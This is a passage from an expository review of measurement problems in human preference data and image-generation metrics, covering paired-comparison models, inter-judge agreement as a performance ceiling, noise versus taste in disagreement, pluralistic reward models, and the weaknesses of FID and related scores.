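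A pattern across many readers is more informative. Both the Thurstone (Case V) and Bradley-Terry models imply that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A's win rate against C is at least as high as the higher of those two win rates. If a large set of choices clearly violates this property, called strong stochastic transitivity, then neither model can reproduce the choices, whatever scores it assigns. Fang and colleagues explain the limit by counting. Ten stories form 45 pairs, each with its own win rate, and the Bradley-Terry model has to reproduce all 45 with nine free numbers.

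*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) says that cycles arise because different attributes decide different comparisons. A reader might choose story A over B for its plot, B over C for its prose, and C over A for its ending. A group can also produce a cycle even when each member is consistent. Suppose one reader ranks the stories A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

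Language models' choices also violate the rule. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested several models on several sets of choices and found significant violations in every combination, which no single ordering with independent noise could explain. A single scale can fit poorly even when the preferences contain no cycles. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) splits preferences into a part that a single scale can represent and a circular part that it can't. Cycles appear only when the circular part is large enough to dominate. When it is small, the scores may still put the stories in the right order but get the margins wrong.

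### What agreement implies about accuracy

Suppose that one story in each pair really is better and that each judge independently picks it with probability p. Two judges agree if both are right, which has probability p², or if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)². Their agreement rate a is therefore:

a = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p, and assuming that judges do better than chance, gives:

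p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

If two equally accurate judges make independent errors and agree on 68% of pairs, the probability p that each judge is right about a pair is (1 + √(2 × 0.68 − 1)) / 2, or 0.80. The judges can disagree on almost a third of the pairs and still each be right about 80% of them, because one judge is right in every disagreement.

A model that always picks the better story would agree with a judge whenever the judge is right, which is 80% of the time. It would therefore agree with the judges more often than they agree with each other, which is 68% of the time. Under these assumptions, so would any model that is right more than 80% of the time.

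Many researchers have treated agreement between human annotators as a ceiling on a classifier's performance. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) was that this agreement approximates an upper bound. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) tested the idea with simulations in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. Two simulated annotators produced labels with a large random element, and a simple model learned from 1,000 of those labels. The annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.16, but the model agreed with them at about 0.35 because it averaged out much of their noise and gave the more probable label every time. Richie and colleagues also cite an earlier review that found 20 real systems that beat human agreement. In the simulations, however, models could fall below the annotators' agreement when they lacked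 information that the annotators used.

The figure of 0.80 could easily be wrong. Two judges who always choose the longer story agree every time, so the formula would give them an accuracy of 100%, regardless of which story is better. The formula also overestimates accuracy when some pairs are harder than others. Suppose half the pairs are obvious and the other half are so close that judges can only guess. Judges would be right 75% of the time and agree 75% of the time, but the formula would give an accuracy of 85%.

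*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) derives an upper limit on judges' accuracy from weaker assumptions. As long as one judge being right doesn't make another less likely to be right, the judges' average accuracy is at most about the square root of their agreement rate. If they agree 68% of the time, the limit is about 82%. The limit still holds when judges share errors, but their real accuracy can then be far below it.

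The conclusion about the ceiling is more reliable than the figure, and it holds even if neither story is better. Let p be the share of all possible judges who prefer the more popular story in a pair. Two random judges agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². A model that picks the more popular story agrees with a random judge with probability p, which is at least as high. The two probabilities are equal only when the judges are unanimous or evenly split, as in the example of obvious and impossible pairs. Beating human agreement may therefore show only that a model is good at predicting what most judges like.

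### How small a difference can judges detect?

A developer comparing two versions of a writing system usually wants to know which one readers prefer. If readers choose the new version's story in 60% of comparisons, the developer needs enough comparisons to rule out luck. The usual standard is a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

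| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | about 200 |
| 55% | about 780 |
| 52% | about 4,900 |

The number of comparisons needed is roughly 2 divided by the square of the gap, so halving the gap quadruples the number. These figures assume that the comparisons are independent. If ten readers all judge the same 20 pairs of stories, they make 200 choices, but the developer has still seen only 20 stories from each system.

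Judges' errors also shrink the measured gap between the two versions. Suppose the new version's story is better in 60% of pairs, but judges are right only 80% of the time. They will choose the new version 56% of the time, because 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56, and the developer will need about 540 comparisons instead of 200. Under the same assumptions as before, the number of comparisons needed rises by a factor of 1/kappa, here 1/0.36.

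Welty and colleagues argue that AI researchers should publish these limits as standard practice. Engineers don't report a length without knowing their instrument's precision and its resolution, the smallest difference it can detect. A metre stick, for example, is too coarse to measure the thickness of a sheet of paper. Yet AI researchers routinely rank systems using human ratings without reporting whether those ratings can detect the differences between the systems.

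Welty and colleagues used WordSim as an example. On its ten-point scale, judges' ratings of the same word pair had a standard deviation of 1.7 on average. To find the resolution, they took 200 combinations of two word pairs and asked new judges which pair was more similar in meaning, or whether they were equally similar. The new answers matched the old averages 95% of the time only when those averages were at least 1.8 points apart. Just over half of all possible combinations are that far apart, so much of the ranking could be arbitrary.

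Welty and colleagues then examined four published systems that researchers had ranked by their correlation with the average ratings, from 0.74 for the worst to 0.84 for the best. They calculated each system's correlation with each judge separately and found that the correlations varied so much between judges that no two systems differed significantly. They concluded that WordSim could not distinguish the four systems.

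That conclusion seems too strong. The original ranking used averages of thirteen ratings, which are much less noisy than one judge's ratings. The same judges had rated the same words for all four systems, so comparing the systems judge by judge would have been a more sensitive test than the one used. The order of the four systems also stayed the same when the measurement was repeated with two new sets of ratings. But the demand is reasonable, and the paper's own figures show why the unit matters. Ratings that are too imprecise to separate two word pairs can still be precise enough to separate two systems across 353 pairs.

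### How well could a perfect predictor do?

Developers often test a reward model or a model judge by its correlation with people's average ratings. Even a model that knew every item's true score would fall short of 1, because the averages still contain random error. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, estimates the highest correlation that any predictor can be expected to reach on a given set of ratings:

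ρ-Perfect = √(variance of true scores / variance of average ratings)

The ceiling is the square root of the reliability of the averages. It would be 0.89 with twelve judges and a reliability of 0.80, and 0.50 with one judge and a reliability of 0.25.

Cumlin estimates the variance of the true scores, which nobody can observe. The variance of an item's individual ratings, divided by the number of ratings, gives the error variance of that item's average. Subtracting the mean of these error variances from the variance of the averages gives this estimate. Because the calculation treats each item separately, it still works when some items have more ratings or more disagreement than others. Cumlin recommends at least 50 items with at least three ratings each.

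If the estimate is right, its square should equal the correlation between two independent rounds of ratings. Cumlin found no public dataset with two rounds, so he simulated them by randomly splitting the judges of four datasets in half:

| Dataset | What people rated | ρ-Perfect squared | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| BVCC | Speech quality | 0.798 | 0.801 |
| MovieLens | Films | 0.734 | 0.728 |
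| SOMOS | Speech quality | 0.258 | 0.297 |
| MERP | Emotional intensity of music | 0.499 | 0.502 |

The match is close except for SOMOS, where it was exact to three decimals when Cumlin instead split each item's ratings in half. A common form of the intraclass correlation did much worse on MovieLens, giving 0.898 when the correlation between the halves was 0.728. This form assumes that every item has the same number of ratings, but MovieLens films had from 5 to 583.

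These checks test only the estimate of random error, because both halves came from the same pool of judges and share its biases. Cumlin also reports that the errors in the two halves had a covariance below 10⁻¹⁸ in every dataset, and takes this as evidence of independence. Real ratings would be very unlikely to produce a covariance so close to zero, so it is probably a by-product of the calculation.

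Cumlin then applied the measure to DNSMOS Pro, a model that predicts how people will rate the quality of recorded speech. On 2,500 clips with five ratings each, its predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the average ratings, against a ceiling of 0.95. On clips with bursts of distortion, the correlation was only 0.39, but the ceiling was also lower, at 0.70. Part of the poor result therefore came from the ratings, which no improvement to the model could fix, and the rest came from the model. If the model's errors are unrelated to the judges' random errors, dividing 0.39 by 0.70 gives the correlation between its predictions and the true scores, about 0.56. More ratings per clip would raise the ceiling but wouldn't improve the model's predictions.

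## Is disagreement between judges error or a difference of taste?

Suppose 100 readers compare a quiet story about a lighthouse with a story about a shipwreck, and each story gets 50 votes. If we average the votes, we treat the stories as equally good and the disagreement as random error. But half the readers may love quiet stories while the other half love shipwrecks, or most readers may have had no preference and picked one to reach the next question.

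The right response to disagreement depends on its cause. If disagreement is noise around a shared true score, the developer should collect more votes and average them. If readers have different tastes, the average may not match anyone's taste, and the developer may need separate scores for different readers. If readers have no preference, more votes won't help, and the developer should discard some answers or ask a better question.

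### Disagreement as noise

One reason to treat disagreement between judges as error is that people also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own questions, then repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

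Answers to political surveys are similarly unstable. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, asked people the same two-choice questions twice within a single survey, with other questions in between. On average across 53 surveys, 23% of respondents changed their answer. People who can't reproduce their own answers are unlikely to reproduce each other's, so Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018), in *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, treat judges' agreement with themselves as an upper bound on their agreement with others.

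The procedure can add to the disagreement. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), which compares preferences for text and audio, found that the order in which options were presented affected people's choices. Researchers usually vary the order so that this effect averages out. But if everyone tends to prefer the clip they heard last, two people with identical tastes may disagree because they heard the clips in opposite orders.

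### Asking the same people twice

All this shows that some disagreement is noise, but not how much. An investigator can find out by asking the same people again. Here are three imaginary groups of readers, all of which split evenly between the two stories:

| Readers | Two different readers disagree | A reader disagrees with their own earlier choice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All choose at random | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
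| Half prefer each story, and choose it 80% of the time | 50% | 32% | 18 points |
| Half prefer each story, and always choose it | 50% | 0% | 50 points |

In the middle row, a reader's two choices differ with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. This rate measures the error within a person. Subtracting it from the rate of disagreement between people leaves the part that comes from stable differences between them. The calculation assumes that readers make their second choice independently of the first, so readers who remember their first choice will look more consistent than they are.

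*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that no analysis can tell the three groups apart if votes are anonymous and each reader votes only once, however many readers vote. Having each reader vote repeatedly still doesn't show why some choose at random. They may have compared the stories and found them equally good, or they may have had no basis for comparing them. The paper groups both kinds of response together as "non-binary" and shows that a developer can measure how common they are only by letting people decline to choose.

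Most preference datasets contain few or no repeated judgments. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) mentions a dataset of 240,000 votes by 90,000 users of LM Arena, a site where visitors vote between chatbot answers. That is an average of fewer than three votes per user, mostly on different questions. *PEBS* (2026), which presents a method for adjusting reward models to individual raters, points out that standard training also ignores who made each choice.

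This is a problem even for a developer who only wants to please readers on average. Suppose 90% of readers slightly prefer story A and choose it 60% of the time, while the other 10% strongly prefer B and choose it 99% of the time. A wins 54% of the votes. On the Bradley-Terry scale, however, the first group favours A by 0.41 and the second favours B by 4.60. The average difference (A minus B) is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so B has the higher average score. One vote per reader can't reveal this, but Aiyer and Shao show that repeated votes from each reader can, although they assume that people who choose more consistently care more about the difference, which may not be true.

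### Disagreement as taste

The same subtraction works for ratings. Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, had 95 women rate 100 abstract paintings and 100 men's faces, then rate them all again a week later. About half the women rated by their own taste, and their ratings varied for these reasons:

| Source of variation | Abstract paintings | Faces |
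|---|---|---|
| Shared taste: some items please people more in general | 15.9% | 44.7% |
| Private taste: a particular person likes a particular item | 46.5% | 25.7% |
| Some people give higher ratings overall | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| Error and differences between sessions | 24.4% | 19.7% |

For paintings, private taste accounted for nearly three times as much variation as shared taste, and about twice as much as error. Without the second session, the study could not have separated private taste from error. Some of the women may have remembered their earlier ratings, which would make private taste look larger, but with 200 items and a week between sessions, memory probably explains only a small part of the variation attributed to private taste.

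The other women rated the items by what they thought people in general would like. For paintings, private taste still accounted for 38.2% of the variation in their ratings, while shared taste accounted for 17.9%. Telling judges to set their own taste aside may therefore not do much to reduce its influence.

Leder and colleagues' results also show how a reliable average can hide disagreement. Two women's ratings of paintings typically correlated at only about 0.2, yet the average ratings had a reliability of 0.92. The average ranking is therefore repeatable, but it would be a poor guide to which paintings any one of the women likes.

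Averaging can also hide opposite preferences. In *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), people answered the same questions about snacks ten times, and most gave the same answers every time. Nine of them preferred fruit snacks to 3 Musketeers bars and 3 Musketeers to M&M's, while six had the reverse order. A developer who averaged these fifteen people's answers would find a weak preference for fruit snacks that none of them has.

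If a person's unusual ratings were only noise, they wouldn't help to predict that person's other ratings. Higashi (2026) tested this in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, using public datasets with about 20,000 raters. For 553 people who had rated artworks, a model of the average person's taste predicted individual ratings with a correlation of 0.43. Adding 100 of a person's own ratings to the model raised the correlation with that person's remaining ratings to 0.58. The improvement was just as large for artworks the model had not seen in training. For the attractiveness of faces, adding 20 ratings per person raised the correlation only from 0.59 to 0.62.

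Higashi also looked at how people's tastes differed. For faces, people seemed to value the same things to different degrees. For artworks, people differed mainly in whether they preferred abstract or figurative art, and 28% of raters leaned the opposite way from the average. Those raters were one end of a continuous spread rather than a separate group, and most people were somewhere in the middle.

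These figures depend on who the raters are. When 129 university students in Japan and China rated some of the same artworks, adjusting the model to each person's priorities improved its predictions only about a quarter as much. So we can only say how much of the disagreement about art was taste within a particular group of people.

### Answers without a preference

Someone may also give an answer without having an opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that researchers should check for this before deciding how to combine people's answers. They distinguish four kinds of response:

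- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but has to say something. The political scientist Philip Converse proposed the idea in 1964, after finding that many people's answers to the same political questions changed almost at random between surveys.
- A constructed preference is one that a person assembles on the spot from whatever stands out. For example, people choose differently when they hear that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when they hear that it has a 10% mortality rate.
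- A measurement artefact comes from a fault in the process, such as a confusing task or a judge who didn't read the response.
- A genuine preference reflects the person's values or tastes, though it may still be weak.

Ghafouri and colleagues would drop or downweight non-attitudes, ask better questions where preferences are constructed, and fix the procedure where there are artefacts. Only genuine preferences would go on to be averaged or modelled separately. They propose four consistency tests to tell the kinds of response apart:

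| What the investigator changes | What should stay the same | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The occasion | The rating of an identical item | A non-attitude |
| The wording | The rating of equivalent content | A constructed preference |
| The order of two responses | The choice between them | Careless answering |
| The item, but not the value at stake | The person's general position | No position, or one still forming |

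Ghafouri and colleagues applied the tests for occasion and wording to two existing datasets. One was PRISM, in which people from many countries rated chatbot responses. In 683 cases, someone had rated two nearly identical exchanges, and in 19.9% of these the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers classified the 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt, response and chatbot were identical. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 artefacts and 1 a genuine but unsettled preference.

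Ghafouri and colleagues describe one person who rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions, which they class as a non-attitude. Another person gave ratings of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers call this a constructed preference because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

These proportions describe a small set of answers already known to be inconsistent, so they don't mean that 57% of all ratings are non-attitudes. The classification also depended partly on whether the researchers thought the content could support a preference. Their finding that all the inconsistent ratings of greetings and similar exchanges were non-attitudes is therefore nearly true by definition.

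In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. For three pairs of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. The wording may have swayed that person, or they may have taken the second request for an engineering problem.

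The more consistent half of the people also gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher, on average, than the other half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent people, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. They describe the 13.2 points as the change in the mean rating after filtering, but in their analysis it is the gap between the two halves. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by about 6.6 points.

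The filtered verdicts may not be better. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could explain part of the link between consistency and strictness. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that filtering improves a reward model.

Political scientists have argued for decades over how to interpret this kind of inconsistency. Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, attributed nearly all of the inconsistency in Converse's data to vague questions. Jenke and King reject both vague questions and respondents' uncertainty about their own preferences as the main cause. In their experiments, instability barely fell when they improved the wording or made sure that respondents knew their own preferences. They conclude that human choice has a large random component, even when people have real preferences.

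Asking people the same question twice can't show whether everyone is slightly inconsistent or some people are answering at random. If 23% change their answer, everyone might have a preference and express it about 87% of the time, or 54% might always give the same answer while the other 46% pick one of two options at random. After ten rounds, the people answering at random would be distinguishable from those who are only slightly inconsistent.

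Ghafouri and colleagues studied harm in chatbot replies, so applying their conclusions to aesthetic judgment is an inference. Leder and colleagues' results suggest that this inference would sometimes be wrong. Their raters scored abstract paintings twice, and the two sets of ratings had an average correlation of 0.71, which would be impossible if most of the answers were non-attitudes. Someone choosing between two competent stories on a subject that bores them may be closer to the person rating "Hi there!".

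### Models that keep the disagreement

Researchers who think disagreement reflects real differences have proposed several alternatives to a single score. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, distinguish three aims. A system could present the range of views people hold, adapt to a stated perspective, or give each answer as often as a given population would. For the lighthouse story, it could offer both versions, ask the reader which kind they like, or write quiet stories half the time.

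A distributional reward model predicts the spread of people's ratings as well as the average. If half the readers rate a story 1 and the other half rate it 5, it has the same average as a story everyone rates 3, but a developer might want to treat the two stories differently. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), which proposes such a model, reports that human ratings often form clusters or opposing camps. Pairwise choices alone may not be enough to train a distributional model, because in Thurstone's formula, doubling both the difference in quality and the spread of impressions leaves every win rate unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) therefore adds rough labels such as good, normal and bad.

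Other proposals give each group its own score. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) describes an earlier system, jury learning, that models every annotator and lets a developer decide how much weight each demographic group gets. Wu and Bodhwani show that a model can be right about the whole population but badly wrong about each group. Suppose 80% of one group and 20% of another prefer option A, and a model predicts the reverse. If the groups are the same size, its overall prediction of 50% is still correct. But smaller groups have fewer respondents, so their scores are less certain. Demographic groups may also be a poor way to divide people by taste, since Higashi's model could tell from a person's art ratings whether they liked abstract art, but not their age or sex.

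A personalised reward model predicts what each user will like. General-purpose reward models are not very good at this. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a reward model with 20 billion parameters was worse at predicting individual users' preferences than a version with 7 billion, so making models bigger does not reliably help.

All these models may fit noise, because they have only a few choices from each user, and the problem is serious if the user would make about a third of those choices differently next week. The standard statistical remedy is partial pooling, which PEBS applies to raters who use the scale differently. Suppose a reader has rated a few sea stories, on average, one point higher than the average reader did. If half the variation in such averages comes from real differences between readers, the model estimates this reader's liking for sea stories at half a point above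 average. As the reader rates more stories, the model relies more on those ratings and less on everyone else's.

The other safeguard is to test the model on judgments it wasn't trained on, as Higashi did, because noise in a person's old ratings can't help to predict new ones. This answers the objection when the predictions improve, as they did for art. It doesn't justify personalising everything, since Higashi detected no improvement for the pleasantness of smells.

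Ghafouri and colleagues worry instead that a more flexible model of noise would still blur the distinction between having no preference and having one that depends on the wording. Partial pooling would pull the estimate for someone who answers at random towards the average, which is probably harmless. But it would not remove a tendency that inconsistent annotators share, such as rating things as less harmful.

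Developers may also get much of the benefit of a pluralist model by averaging judges' ratings. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) compared ways of handling disagreement when training a model to be less toxic. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, and averaging the ratings reduced it by 0.229. Methods that discarded ratings did worse. Taking a majority vote reduced toxicity by 0.158, and using only the cases where everyone agreed reduced it by 0.039.

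### Judges who answer different questions

Two judges may disagree because they understand the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on. Similarly, one reader may call a story well written because its sentences are clear, and another because its images are original. If groups of people understand a question differently, it doesn't measure the same thing in each group, so it lacks measurement invariance.

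Consistency tests can't detect when readers disagree because they interpret a word differently. A reader who always takes "well written" to mean clear will give the same answers next week, and so will appear to have a stable taste. In the worked table, that reader's disagreement with another would count as a stable difference between people. The difference is stable, but it may only be in how they use the word. The two might agree completely if the developer asked them separately about clarity and originality.

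*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) shows how hard it is to tell error from a difference of taste. It trained a separate model on each reader's judgments of stories and found that readers weighted features of the text differently. The readers fell into two broad clusters that matched their backgrounds. These clusters could reflect different tastes, different interpretations of the question, or both.

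To find out, an investigator can interview readers about how they understood the question. With enough data, they can also test for differential item functioning, which occurs when people from different groups answer one question differently even though they otherwise judge alike. If two groups give the same stories similar marks for clarity, originality and plot but different marks for being "well written", they probably understand that phrase differently. The developer should then change the question, whereas personalisation would be the better response to a difference in taste.

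A more exact question can raise agreement, as it did for Otani and colleagues' realism ratings, but it can also replace the quality people care about with a different one. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) describes a study of television violence in which researchers defined violence precisely enough for their coders to agree, but the coders then put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as a crime drama full of fights.

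## How is the realism of generated images measured?

Suppose a company asks three image generators for a thousand pictures of dogs each. The first produces the same realistic picture of a spaniel every time, so the set has poor coverage, meaning that it leaves out most of the range of real dog photographs. The second covers every breed, but its realism is poor because many of the dogs have five legs. The third produces varied, realistic pictures of cats, so its only failure is that the pictures don't match the prompt.

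People use "image quality" to mean realism, coverage or match to a prompt. The most widely used score, Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), combines realism and coverage in a single number and does not measure match to the prompt.

### Fréchet Inception Distance

Researchers often compute FID on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories such as cheeseburger and hot-air balloon. It has about 1.2 million training photographs and a separate validation set of 50,000. The usual procedure has four steps:

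1. Generate 50,000 images, 50 for each category.
2. Feed the generated images and the training photographs into Inception-v3, a neural network trained to name the object in a photograph. Near its output, the network describes each image with 2,048 numbers, called features.
3. For each set of images, calculate the mean of every feature and the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together.
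4. Treat each set as a bell curve in 2,048 dimensions with that mean and covariance, and calculate the distance between the two curves.

With μ for the means, Σ for the covariance matrices, and r and g for the real and generated images, the distance is:

FID = ‖μr − μg‖² + Tr(Σr + Σg − 2(ΣrΣg)^½)

The first term is the squared distance between the means. The second term compares the spreads. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With one feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations.

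Suppose real photographs have a mean of 5 on that feature and a standard deviation of 2. A generator whose images have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1 gets 1 + 1 = 2. A generator that repeats one average picture has the right mean but no spread, so it gets 0 + 4 = 4. FID therefore penalises a lack of variety even when every picture is realistic. But if half of a generator's images score exactly 3 and the other half exactly 7, their mean is 5 and their standard deviation is 2, so the generator gets a perfect 0 even if most real photographs score close to 5.

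FID defines the realism of a set of images as how closely the means and covariances of its Inception features match those of a reference set, ImageNet. It doesn't measure whether any particular image looks real. It also doesn't measure whether the images match their prompts, so shuffling the category labels among the generated images would leave FID unchanged.

The choice of network matters too. Small flaws in texture or shape often reveal that an image was generated, but Ristori, Bindini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* that training a network to name objects teaches it to disregard such flaws as long as the object stays recognisable.

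### Precision and recall

Some researchers prefer to measure realism and coverage separately. A common pair of scores for this is precision and recall, where "precision" is unrelated to a measurement's random error. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues, 2026) explains how they work. A computer draws a ball in feature space around each real photograph, reaching as far as its nearest neighbour among the other real photographs, or its third or fifth nearest. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one of these balls. Recall is the share of real photographs that fall inside at least one ball drawn the same way around the generated images.

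The balls can be so large that they include images unlike any photograph. Vashist and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to 5,000 images, and precision and recall stayed at 1.00 even though the damage was visible. The scores also depend heavily on the size of the balls. For one generator's images, precision was 0.52 when each ball reached to the nearest neighbour, 0.78 when it reached to the third nearest and 0.95 when it reached to the tenth.

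Recall can also be misleadingly low. When Vashist and colleagues tested a set of 10,000 real photographs with five copies of each, recall fell to 0. Each photograph's nearest neighbours were its own copies, so the balls around the photographs had a radius of zero.

### Asking people to spot the fake

The most direct test of realism is to show people an image and ask whether it is real or generated. Ristori and colleagues describe a standard version called HYPE∞, which scores a generator by the human error rate, the share of these judgments that are wrong. If half the images are real, an error rate of 50% means people do no better than guessing.

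A high error rate doesn't always mean the images are convincing. A suspicious viewer who calls everything fake would also be wrong half the time, so reporting the errors on real and generated images separately helps. The test also doesn't measure coverage, because the generator with only one spaniel could do well as long as no viewer saw that spaniel twice.

Ristori and colleagues used error rates from earlier human studies to check automatic scores. If FID measures realism as people see it, generators with a lower FID should fool people more often, so the correlation between FID and human error rate should be close to −1. The table also shows the same distance computed with features from DINOv2, a newer network that learned from images without category labels.

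| Kind of image | Generators | FID (Inception features) | Same distance, DINOv2 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 (tiny pictures of objects) | 13 | −0.96 | −0.98 |
| ImageNet | 11 | 0.37 | −0.76 |
| Bedrooms | 7 | −0.15 | −0.93 |
| Faces | 9 | −0.61 | −0.50 |

On ImageNet, where researchers most often report FID, generators with better FID scores if anything fooled people less. But the correlation of 0.37 comes from only 11 generators, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.8. Precision and recall computed from Inception features did no better on ImageNet, with correlations of 0.17 and −0.15. DINOv2 features worked much better on ImageNet and bedrooms, but not on faces. All these generators are older than the ones that now compete for the lowest FID.

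Ristori and colleagues propose training a new classifier for each generator to tell its images from real ones. These classifiers are often far better than people at the task, so their accuracy alone is a poor guide to human perception. The score therefore also uses how strong the classifier's evidence is across each image. Its correlation with human error ranged from −0.69 to −0.96 across the four kinds of image. This was more consistent than FID's correlation, though the DINOv2 distance did better on two of the four.

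### Where FID goes wrong

By FID, the best generators are now more realistic than real photographs. Yang, Geng and colleagues measured ImageNet's validation photographs against its training photographs and got a score of 1.68 (*Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, 2026). The score isn't zero because the two sets contain different photographs. Many recent generators score below 1.5.

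People can still see a difference between generated images and real photographs. Yang and colleagues showed volunteers two grids of nine images from the same category and asked which had the higher visual fidelity. Across this test and a related one, 17 people cast 2,929 votes. In comparisons with each generator, volunteers chose the real photographs more often. The test measured preference, so it doesn't show how often people would mistake a generated image for a photograph.

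FID also depends on the number of images. Vashist and colleagues drew random sets of real photographs from ImageNet's training set and scored them as if a generator had made them:

| Real photographs in the set | FID |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.13 |
| 30,000 | 1.37 |
| 50,000 | 0.85 |

The photographs in all three sets are equally real. With fewer images, the estimates of the mean and covariance contain more random error, which nearly always makes the two sets being compared look further apart and so biases the score. Two FIDs are therefore comparable only if they use the same number of images. When Vashist and colleagues generated 100,000 images per model instead of the usual 50,000, one generator scored 0.39, compared with the 0.72 that Yang and colleagues had reported.

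Vashist and colleagues also take these results as evidence that a low FID doesn't require good coverage. A program that only replayed 50,000 stored ImageNet photographs could never produce a new image, but it would have an FID of 0.85, better than every generator in their comparison except those trained directly to lower a Fréchet distance.

Even unrecognisable images can get a good FID. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) started from random noise and adjusted 512 images until the mean and covariance of their Inception features matched those of real photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for 512 real photographs that had not been used as the reference. Both scores are high because the sets are small. The cause is the same as in the example of images scoring 3 or 7. Chen proves that for any set of features with some variation, there is a different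 distribution with the same mean and covariance, which FID can't distinguish from the original.

Even when no one is trying to exploit FID, it can get worse as images improve. In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, Lee and Kim (2026) studied Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older generator that starts from noise and removes it in steps. Taking more steps reduces the numerical error in each image, and increasing the guidance setting makes each image match its prompt more closely. Both changes raised the images' average score from ImageReward, a model that scores an image for a given prompt, but worsened FID when the reference was COCO, a collection of captioned photographs of everyday scenes.

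To find out why, Lee and Kim split FID into a sum of contributions from different directions in feature space. One direction out of 2,048 accounted for 24% of FID, and for about two-thirds of its increase as the number of steps rose from 15 to 50. They compared this direction with 24 photographic concepts, and simplicity of composition matched it best. COCO's photographs are often cluttered, while the generated images tended to show a single clear subject, especially with more steps.

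So FID had detected a real difference between the two sets, but not a fault in the individual images. Someone who wants one good picture of a dog won't mind that the generator leaves out the clutter, but a researcher who needs images that represent everyday scenes might, so a single score can't measure how well the generator suits both of them.

### Two proposed repairs

Vashist and colleagues propose replacing the balls in precision and recall with plain distances. Chamfer-Fidelity is the average distance, in feature space, from each generated image to the nearest real photograph. Chamfer-Coverage is the average distance from each real photograph to the nearest generated image. Lower scores are better on both measures.

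The two scores respond to different faults, as they should. When Vashist and colleagues cut a set of real photographs from 1,000 categories to 100, coverage worsened from 10.09 to 12.99, while fidelity barely changed, from 11.21 to 11.15. The scores also separate generators with similar FIDs. StyleGAN-XL has an FID of 2.09 and DiT-XL/2 has one of 1.92. With DINOv2 features, however, their fidelity scores are 76.17 and 58.00, and their coverage scores are 62.56 and 53.91. Because each score is an average over individual images, a developer can also find the images that were furthest from any photograph.

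Chamfer distance still depends on the network that supplies the features. With Inception features, 10,000 images from a generator called iMF-XL/2 scored 10.50 for fidelity, slightly better than the 10.59 of 10,000 real photographs, the same absurd result that FID gives. Vashist and colleagues use DINOv2 for their main comparison and leave the question of which network is best to future work. Coverage scores also improve with the number of images, from 10.57 for 10,000 real photographs to 9.56 for 50,000. Vashist and colleagues consider this an advantage, since a denser set leaves smaller gaps, but scores are therefore comparable only between sets of the same size. A generator that copied all the reference photographs would get a perfect 0 for both fidelity and coverage.

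Yang and colleagues compute the Fréchet distance with six networks instead of one. Raw distances from different networks aren't comparable, so for each network they divide the generated images' distance from the training photographs by the validation photographs' distance from them. A ratio of 1 means the generated images are as close to the training photographs as other real photographs are. They call the average of the six ratios FDr⁶.

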